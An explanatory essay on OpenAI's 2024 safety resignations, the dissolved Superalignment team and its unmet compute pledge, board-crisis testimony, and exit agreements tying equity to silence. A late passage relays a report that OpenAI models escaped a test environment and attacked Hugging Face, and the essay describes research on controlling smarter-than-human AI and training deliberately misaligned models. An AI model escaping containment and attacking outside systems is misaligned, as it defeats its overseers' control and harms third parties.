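# OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and exit agreements as evidence about working with AI labs

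## Why people worried about AI risk worked with OpenAI

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. That month, reporters revealed that OpenAI had been telling departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Many people who feared a catastrophe from AI had joined OpenAI, funded it or encouraged others to work there. The news led them, and people considering the same choice, to ask whether that had been a mistake.

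Like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Engagement means funding, joining, advising or recruiting for such a lab in the hope of making it safer. Outsiders may wonder why anyone who thought AI might end in disaster would help a company build it.

### Two overlapping communities

The argument over working with AI labs was mainly between two communities. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, and many of them distrust the frontier labs. Effective altruists (EAs) try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and their movement has led many people to work on AI safety, some inside the labs. The two groups overlap considerably, and about a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey called themselves effective altruists.

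Some individuals worried about AI risk have also joined AI labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was about to take a job at Anthropic after working since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the EA movement. He believes that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. Although the same estimate could be used to argue that nobody should work there, he thought that doing so might be the best way for him to help.

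Opinion among well-informed people was just as mixed before the events of 2024. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, asked 22 of them whether someone hoping to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. Eleven replied, with a range of views. So a "camp" in this dispute means a view about working with AI labs, and the forum a person reads is a poor guide to which view they hold.

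### The theory of inside influence

Supporters of engagement reasoned that contributing money or talent to a lab would gain them a board seat, a safety team or a senior job. The people in those positions would then improve the lab's decisions when it came close to building very powerful AI. "Inside presence" means having such people on the staff or the board.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained this reasoning when it gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the work the money funded. It thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

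Much of the case rests on that last point. If, for illustration, each of the three steps has an even chance of succeeding, the whole chain succeeds one time in eight. Someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake may still find that chance worth taking. The drawback is that the lab gets the money, skilled staff and good reputation immediately, whether or not anyone ever improves a decision.

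Critics who expected the plan to fail at the first step worried that it would lend OpenAI credibility. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI had so little need for the grant money that it must have been getting something else, the grantmaker's public backing for OpenAI as a safety project. A commenter replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement because it already had funds, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman answered that he worried people a year later would see the grant and mistake it for a consensus. A related worry is safety-washing, which means using safety staff or statements to look responsible without acting responsibly.

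Supplying labs with talent raises the same problem as supplying them with money. Remmelt argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers do more harm than good by working at the labs. 80,000 Hours disagreed, and thought lab work, including work outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Its 2023 review of lab careers did describe the broad advancement of AI capabilities "overall as probably harmful", because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. It still recommended some lab jobs, arguing that a leading and careful lab could do things nobody else could: test its own systems for danger and warn others, use early AI systems for safety research, set standards that other labs might copy, and lobby governments with some credibility.

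The plan could also fail because an employee with a safety title might have no power, or might stop wanting to use it. 80,000 Hours told readers that they would probably not influence many specific decisions unless they became very senior. It said the rest could still become part of the lab's "conscience", complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. Some of the experts it consulted warned that people absorb the views of those around them, so a worried researcher might stop worrying without hearing a good argument for doing so. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep up friendships outside the lab, save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months, and avoid any financial position that would make leaving hard. That last piece of advice was relevant to OpenAI's employees, because the company's exit agreements put departing employees' equity at stake.

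Some critics accepted the points about the seat and the team but doubted the final step, in which an insider changes a decision or raises the alarm at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, gives three reasons for doubt. Labs worry about leaks and will probably keep the most important information among senior researchers, restricting it further as the stakes rise. An insider gets only one chance to sound the alarm. The alarm also has to be clear, which is hard for someone who has seen only part of the evidence.

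Someone can accept one of these objections without accepting the others. A person who agrees with Hoffman's point about endorsement can still think that an existing safety team does useful work. A person who thinks junior employees are powerless may still have high hopes for a board seat, since directors can vote on who runs the company. OpenAI's history includes a test of that hope.

### OpenAI from its founding to the board crisis

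OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later testified that he and his cofounders did not want any one person in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across every subject (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Elon Musk, a cofounder, gave $38 million in the early years but left the board in 2018 after the others refused to give him control.

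According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the founders created a for-profit company because they had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money or attract enough top researchers to compete. The for-profit sat underneath the nonprofit, whose board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, so a board seat looked very valuable to people who worried about AI. The directors were accountable to a mission that mentioned safety, rather than to shareholders as at an ordinary company.

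A group of senior staff left OpenAI in late 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic, which presented itself as a lab that would put safety first. Click2Houston (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among Anthropic's founders. Supporters of working with AI labs could see this as evidence that experience inside one lab had equipped people to start a more careful one. To critics, Anthropic could look like one more company racing to build the same technology, and OpenAI had lost many of the people through whom outsiders might have hoped to influence it.

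The board used its power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave the public no examples. Staff protested. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified years later that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, regretted it and voted to have him back. Altman returned within days, and a new board took over.

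Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was another of the four, gave her account the following May. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well those processes were working. The charge about safety processes is more serious for anyone relying on a board seat to make a lab safer.

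Her ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, has pointed out that developers had had access to the underlying model since March 2022, and staff reportedly thought of the release as a low-key research preview. But her broader complaint has since gained support from sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit business.

- Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).
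- Murati said that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, relays this from press reports of her deposition.
- Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the board.

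None of these witnesses is disinterested. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies, and Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. But they had different reasons to dislike or protect Altman, and Murati had wanted him to stay, which makes her testimony harder to attribute to a grudge. Altman denied the central charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but his claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

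The episode weakened the case for trying to influence OpenAI from inside in two ways. The directors had the legal power that supporters of engagement had hoped for, and they used it to dismiss Sam Altman, but the decision was reversed within a week because staff would not accept it. By Toner's account, the directors had also lacked information throughout, as critics had predicted junior employees would. Supporters can answer that the board handled the dismissal badly and that a better-prepared board, with its reasons ready to publish, might have won. Murati's demand for a fuller justification gives that answer some support.

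### Three readings of May 2024

Six months later came the resignations, the end of the Superalignment team and the exit agreements. People drew three different lessons from them.

One reading of the 2024 departures and exit agreements is that the critics of working with OpenAI were right. They had warned that money, talent and goodwill would strengthen the company and do little for safety, and it then behaved as they had expected. On this reading, people should have seen this earlier and should be slower to trust a lab again.

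One argument for working inside AI labs is that safety-minded staff made a lab better than it would have been without them, even though many eventually left. They did research, argued for caution and learned things that outsiders could not, and some told the public what they had seen.

On one reading, the fault lies only with OpenAI and its leadership, which leaves open whether working with Anthropic or Google DeepMind is a good idea.

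Some of these readings are compatible. Someone might think that the critics were right about OpenAI but that the lesson doesn't apply to other labs. The vindication and inside-presence readings are harder to combine, although someone could believe that OpenAI's safety staff did some good and that the harms of working with the company still outweighed it.

### How strong is a piece of evidence?

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. It guards against the easy mistake of counting an event as proof of one's own view just because the event fits.

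Suppose someone wonders whether the neighbours have gone on holiday, and sees that their car is missing. If they were away, the car would be gone nine times in ten. If they were at home, it would still be gone three times in ten, because people go shopping. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. To use it, multiply the odds one would have given beforehand:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

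If the chance that the neighbours were on holiday seemed to be one in five, the odds were 1 to 4. The missing car raises the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%, so the neighbours are still more likely to be at home.

If the observer also sees no lights on at noon, that is nearly as likely with the neighbours at home as with them on holiday. If the probabilities are 90% and 99%, the ratio is 1.1, and this clue alone would raise a one-in-five chance of a holiday only to about 22%. It would also be a mistake to count an empty drive and the absence of engine noise at eight in the morning as separate clues, because both result from the missing car.

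Supporters of working with OpenAI, as well as critics, would have expected some resignations, because 80,000 Hours had listed resigning among the useful things an insider can do. The resignations of May 2024 therefore support the critics only to the extent that these particular people were more likely to leave at that time, and for the reasons they gave, if the critics were right. OpenAI's bad conduct is about as probable if the fault lies with OpenAI alone as it is if every frontier lab has the same fault, so only the record of the other labs can distinguish those two explanations.

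## The Superalignment team: the promise, the resignations and the dissolution

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a four-year deadline. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They had no way to steer or control such a system. The main technique at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, so it stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge.

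The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) about as well as a person, and then run it at very large scale. They would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't. They would automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. All this takes a lot of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and it would take more if the plan succeeded, because running the automated researcher also takes compute.

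### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made its compute promise twice on the same page, in slightly different words. At the top, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its chief research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute.

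The amount was the clearest part of the promise. "Secured to date" presumably meant a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned or had on order in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. People soon remembered the promise as larger. A member of the team told TechCrunch, in a report that OODA Loop excerpted, that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's compute, with no mention of a date. The second wording also left room for OpenAI to count other teams' work towards the total.

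The timing was even vaguer. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team who said that nobody told the team which schedule applied. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still technically kept its promise.

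Leike expected a lot. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted him saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and reported that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one.

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one,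 but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The six anonymous sources all knew the same team, so their accounts are not six independent checks. Researchers generally want more chips than they get, and Kahn had no figure for how often OpenAI refused other teams' flex requests. Still, OpenAI's public pledge makes the refusals harder to excuse, however it treated other teams.

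In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*, posted as thezvi.

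The 1–2% figure is a share of OpenAI's total compute, which was presumably growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of it would equal 2–4% of the original amount, still less than the 5% a year that an even spread implies. By this rough estimate, the figure fits only a schedule that left nearly all the compute to the end. But according to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been planning to deliver the compute in the fourth year, she could have told him to wait. The conversation was private, and the magazine's account may rest on one person's memory.

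Leike also told the New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". Some people who cared about safety stayed at OpenAI partly because of a promise that, if the account is right, the company's technology chief did not believe in. This is close to what critics of engagement had feared.

### February to May 2024

The departures came over three months.

- On 15 February William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned. When people asked him why, he answered "no comment".
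- On 11 April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, accusing them of leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had contributed to the July 2023 announcement.
- By 18 April Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had quit. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", and he refused to sign the company's exit agreement.
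- On 14 May, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. News of Leike's resignation followed almost at once.
- On 17 May Leike published his reasons. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs.

These exits don't all mean the same thing, because OpenAI fired two of the four people on the list besides the two leaders. Only someone who had seen the alleged leak could say whether it was a pretext for firing them. Mowshowitz thought the breach sounded technical and harmless, but he allowed that OpenAI might have had no choice.

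By the time Sutskever left OpenAI, he had not been at work since the board crisis of November 2023, in which he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, according to Kahn's sources. They said he had no part in directing the team after the crisis, and they thought he was the only person on it with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the team's compute shortage got worse after the crisis, and another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

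That disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to work inside a lab. If the team lacked compute from the beginning, OpenAI had made a promise it was not going to keep, and better internal politics would not have helped much. If the shortage got bad only after November, the team had some influence for a few months, but that influence depended on one man's good relationship with the chief executive.

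### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's answer

Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted more effort spent on security, safety and alignment, including preparation for the next generation of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that its research was getting harder. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous, and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

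Journalists could check the complaint about compute, and they found people who supported it. The complaint about culture was broader and more serious, since a company's processes determine whether anyone examines a model properly before its release. But Leike gave no example of a release that had gone wrong and didn't name Altman or anyone else, so readers had to rely on his position and reputation.

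Altman first acknowledged that there was much more to do on safety. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a joint reply. They thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. This would take tight feedback loops, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", they said. Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. Mowshowitz complained that the reply contained no new information and did not address Leike's concerns.

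Despite the polite wording, the two sides disagreed over how much a company should spend now on addressing a failure that its present products may not show. Testing each model closely works as long as testers can tell good behaviour from bad, and Leike and Sutskever had founded their team on the expectation that testers would one day be unable to. Both sides favoured experiments, and the 2023 plan relied on studying the problem in existing models.

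OpenAI handed research on the risks of more powerful models to another cofounder, John Schulman, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). The company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. This has some merit, since people who work beside the builders of a model may notice problems sooner than a separate group would. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

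Kokotajlo, by then a public critic of OpenAI, confirmed part of the company's account. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Schulman had left by August, about three months after taking over.

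### Counting the departures

Three counts circulated in 2024, and each used a different idea of who belonged to the safety staff.

| Source of the count | Period | Who counts as safety staff | Left | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, May 2024 | Previous six months | Researchers known for safety work on any team, without one policy and legal specialist | 7 | About 20, but this is the Superalignment team alone |
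| Kahn, May 2024 | "Recent months" | Safety researchers from several teams, including Sutskever and Leike | At least 8 | Not given |
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman, August 2024 | 2024 to date | Staff working on issues related to AGI safety | About 14 | About 30 |

Mowshowitz compared his seven departures with a team of about 20, a size he took from an interview Leike had given six months earlier. The seven included people from outside the team, such as Kokotajlo, so dividing one number by the other to get 35% overstates the share of the team that left. Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner clearly belonged to it, and four out of 20 is 20%. If about 25 people remained after the two leaders left, as Kahn reported, the team had probably grown to nearly 30, and the share falls to about 14%. These percentages understate the damage of losing both leaders.

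It was also unclear whom to count. Mowshowitz left out Cullen O'Keefe because he worked on policy and legal questions, but a commenter on LessWrong replied that O'Keefe had probably been on the same team as Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 47% of the AGI safety staff had gone, and the number of departures is credible. Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, or in the same wave. Adding them to Mowshowitz's seven gives 15 names, close to Kokotajlo's 14 or so. The total of 30 is less certain, because it was Kokotajlo's own estimate and he had left in April on bad terms. OpenAI's spokesperson gave Goldman a general defence of the company's safety record but no figure. Kokotajlo also seems to have been following a fixed group of people, so his figures would leave out any replacements.

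It was also unclear who counted as a safety researcher. In May, Mowshowitz listed Schulman and Jeffrey Wu among the prominent people still at OpenAI who had no clear "safety branding". By August both had left, and Goldman included them in her list of lost AGI safety staff. Counting people as safety staff only once they have left tends to overstate the exodus.

### Would they have left anyway?

People often leave fast-growing technology companies, so only departures above the normal rate can count as evidence for the critics. To show a pattern, Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to rank OpenAI's current and former employees by their importance to AGI safety. On average, more than 70% of the people named had left, including everyone in the top five of each list. A LessWrong commenter objected and ran the same prompt with "capabilities" in place of "safety", using only GPT-4o, and found that about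 60% had left. The commenter still found the events alarming but wanted a comparison group.

Both percentages are weak evidence. Chatbots name people who appear in their training data, and researchers who quit publicly or start a rival company get more press than those who stay. The two lists probably shared some names, since Sutskever was prominent in both kinds of work. They also drew on everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, so someone who left in 2020 counted the same as someone who left in May 2024. If each list had ten names, the gap between 70% and 60% would be one person.

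A slightly better comparison comes from four papers that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. They had 29 OpenAI authors, possibly with some names counted twice, and only five still worked at the company in October 2024. The group lost roughly a third of its remaining members each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about seven people in eight months, while Kokotajlo's figures give 14.

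So safety staff may have been leaving at about twice the usual pace, although the comparison could be biased in either direction. The earlier group includes people who left to found Anthropic, several of them over safety by most accounts, which inflates the "normal" rate. But 2024 was a turbulent year for the whole company, so the higher rate may not be specific to safety staff. In the spring, OpenAI lost its head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, its head of social impact and a vice president of people within weeks. Murati and two senior researchers announced their departures on the same day in September. The right benchmark would be turnover among all research staff over the same months, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published.

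Several people may leave for the same reason when their team loses its leaders and is then dissolved, so treating each departure as a separate judgement on OpenAI could count one event many times. Kokotajlo described colleagues "individually giving up" without coordination, but he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons.

### The teams that came after

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree.

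His exit was friendlier than Leike's. He said the limits on what he could publish had become too much and that he would have more impact and independence outside OpenAI. He accused nobody of breaking a promise and expected the company to keep investing in its safety culture. Counting departures gives the two men equal weight, though only Leike left in open conflict with the leadership.

Some of Brundage's projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which Altman had announced a month earlier under Joshua Achiam. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other groups and that Achiam would become "chief futurist".

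Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026 after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese in the new position of vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

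In the latest case, which is disputed, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the explanation that this was part of a restructuring.

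OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI and the newspaper describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff each handle one kind of risk, and Constantin noted that nobody seemed to have lost a job. It is unclear whether anyone below Jain is still responsible for considering all the risks together.

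A reorganisation alone is weak evidence, because a company growing as fast as OpenAI, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, will redraw its teams often. It is more useful to ask who does the work afterwards. By OpenAI's account, cybersecurity and biological risks still have named owners. It is harder to tell who now works on the Superalignment team's question of how to control systems smarter than the people overseeing them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI. Tech Brew reported that Altman, in his New Yorker interview, distanced himself from much of traditional AI safety but expected the company to continue with safety projects "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

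OpenAI also added safety oversight and staff during these years. In May 2024 it set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. In February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness.

### What the Musk trial added

Musk's lawsuit put some former insiders under oath in the spring of 2026, but it was poorly suited to investigating safety. ABC News reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk said he would appeal against the verdict, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The most specific figures on the Superalignment team's compute still come from journalists' anonymous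 sources.

Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had co-led the team, so one would expect him to hold roughly this view.

Rosie Campbell's evidence is more useful because she gave sworn testimony about the same change Leike described, and she was not on the team that had been fighting for compute. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, AGI Readiness, which may have coloured her view. She testified that when she arrived, OpenAI was focused on research and people often talked about AGI and safety, but over time it became "more like a product-focused organization".

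She also gave the kind of example that Leike's posts lacked. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Campbell said this model posed no great risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, made a similar point about process. The episode dates from before the Superalignment team existed, which suggests that OpenAI's trouble following its own safety procedures began before the fight over compute or Altman's return.

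When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a great deal of money, which was the company's reason for selling products. She also said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company that Musk founded.

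## How the exit agreements tied equity to silence

Former staff such as William Saunders had said little about why they left, and Jan Leike's first public words about his own departure were "I resigned". On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She wrote that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff, which banned them for life from criticizing the company and forbade them to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke its terms, could lose their equity.

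### Pay that only OpenAI could turn into cash

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units (PPUs), the company's substitute for shares. A PPU gave its holder a claim on future profits, up to a cap, but no vote. Piper noted that equity at such companies can be worth far more than salary. OpenAI issued the units through a holding company, Aestas, and set out the rules for them in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023).

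A quarter of each grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after 30 months had therefore vested 62.5% of the grant and lost the remainder, as is normal in the technology industry. Technology employees generally regard the vested part as theirs, like salary they have already been paid.

Unlike Google employees, who can sell vested shares on the stock market, OpenAI employees could not transfer their units without the company's consent. The first page of the Aestas agreement also warned that the company might never make a profit. To turn units into cash, employees therefore relied on tender offers, sales that OpenAI arranged from time to time. Under the agreement, Aestas's manager, an OpenAI company with Sam Altman as chief executive, could decide the timing and price of each sale, who could take part and how many units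 they could sell. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

### What departing staff signed

Under the Aestas agreement, a departing employee had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or the company would cancel their units, including vested ones. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Employers often ask for one, usually in exchange for severance pay. The agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so new employees were agreeing to sign, years later, a document they had not seen.

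The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned consisted of a letter and a contract called the General Release. The contract included a very broad release of claims, covering discrimination, unpaid wages and retaliation against whistleblowers as far as the law allowed. It also contained several promises about the future.

- The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This nondisparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
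- The employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The only people they could tell were a lawyer, a tax adviser, a spouse, parents and children, and the employee was liable if one of these told anyone else.
- The employee promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers, or current or prospective staff. Read literally, this could cover advising a friend to turn down a job there.
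- The employee promised to keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential, and the examples included "staffing", "policies" and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets.

If an employee broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages, ask for a court order, and recover its legal fees and the equity. In return for accepting these terms, the employee kept their vested units. OpenAI did not agree to avoid disparaging the employee. The employee also had to declare that they were signing voluntarily and without duress.

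The contract's exceptions let former staff give information to state and federal agencies, take part in investigations and use their rights under labour law, which protects some talk between workers about their conditions. So the nondisparagement clause mainly restricted what they could tell the public, journalists, potential recruits and colleagues in AI safety. These audiences mattered most to anyone deciding whether to work with OpenAI, because no agency was then responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe.

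### Seven days to decide

OpenAI's letter repeated the 60-day deadline, but the General Release attached to it became void after seven days. An employee who did not sign within the week would need a new copy from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out. When two employees asked for more time to find a lawyer or read the papers, OpenAI's representatives resisted, according to emails Vox published on 22 May in a second report by Piper. One representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book".

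Most people then signed. One person did not sign and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. If he refused to sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would keep his units but have no practical way to sell them. The papers also required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with all of OpenAI's policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI buy back former employees' units at any time for cash equal to their "fair market value". Former employees told CNBC that for each grant they had to file a US tax form listing the units' fair market value as $0, and they wanted to know whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. That would have been hard to justify, because a claim on future profits may be worth nothing for tax purposes when it is granted and a great deal later, and investors valued the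 company at more than $80 billion. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender offer price.

A departing employee who signs pays nothing and keeps her equity units, but she gives up the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, to warn people against working there, and to explain why she has gone quiet. If she refuses, she has to guess what OpenAI will do.

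| What OpenAI does if she refuses | Chance | Her loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels her units | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Keeps her out of tender offers | 30% | About $1 million, because she may wait years to sell | $300,000 |
| Nothing | 60% | None | $0 |

On average, refusing would cost her $500,000. If the units are most of what she owns, she will probably fear the risk more than that average suggests. She would turn the agreement down only if she cared a great deal about being able to criticise OpenAI, and most people leaving a job don't plan to denounce their employer.

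The threat to cancel vested equity could work without OpenAI ever carrying it out, because if nearly everyone signs, there is hardly anyone left to punish. OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity, but one would expect that whether the threat was empty or very effective, so the statement is almost no evidence of how much pressure people felt.

The secrecy clause made the threat stronger. If the engineer could have learned from earlier leavers that nobody had lost any units, she might have lowered her estimate of the chance of cancellation from 10% to 1%, reducing her expected loss from refusing to $320,000. A good lawyer might have told her the same, but she had a week to find one. The pressure also continued after she signed. If she thought there was a 2% chance that OpenAI would take back her units over a critical article, her expected loss from publishing it would be $40,000.

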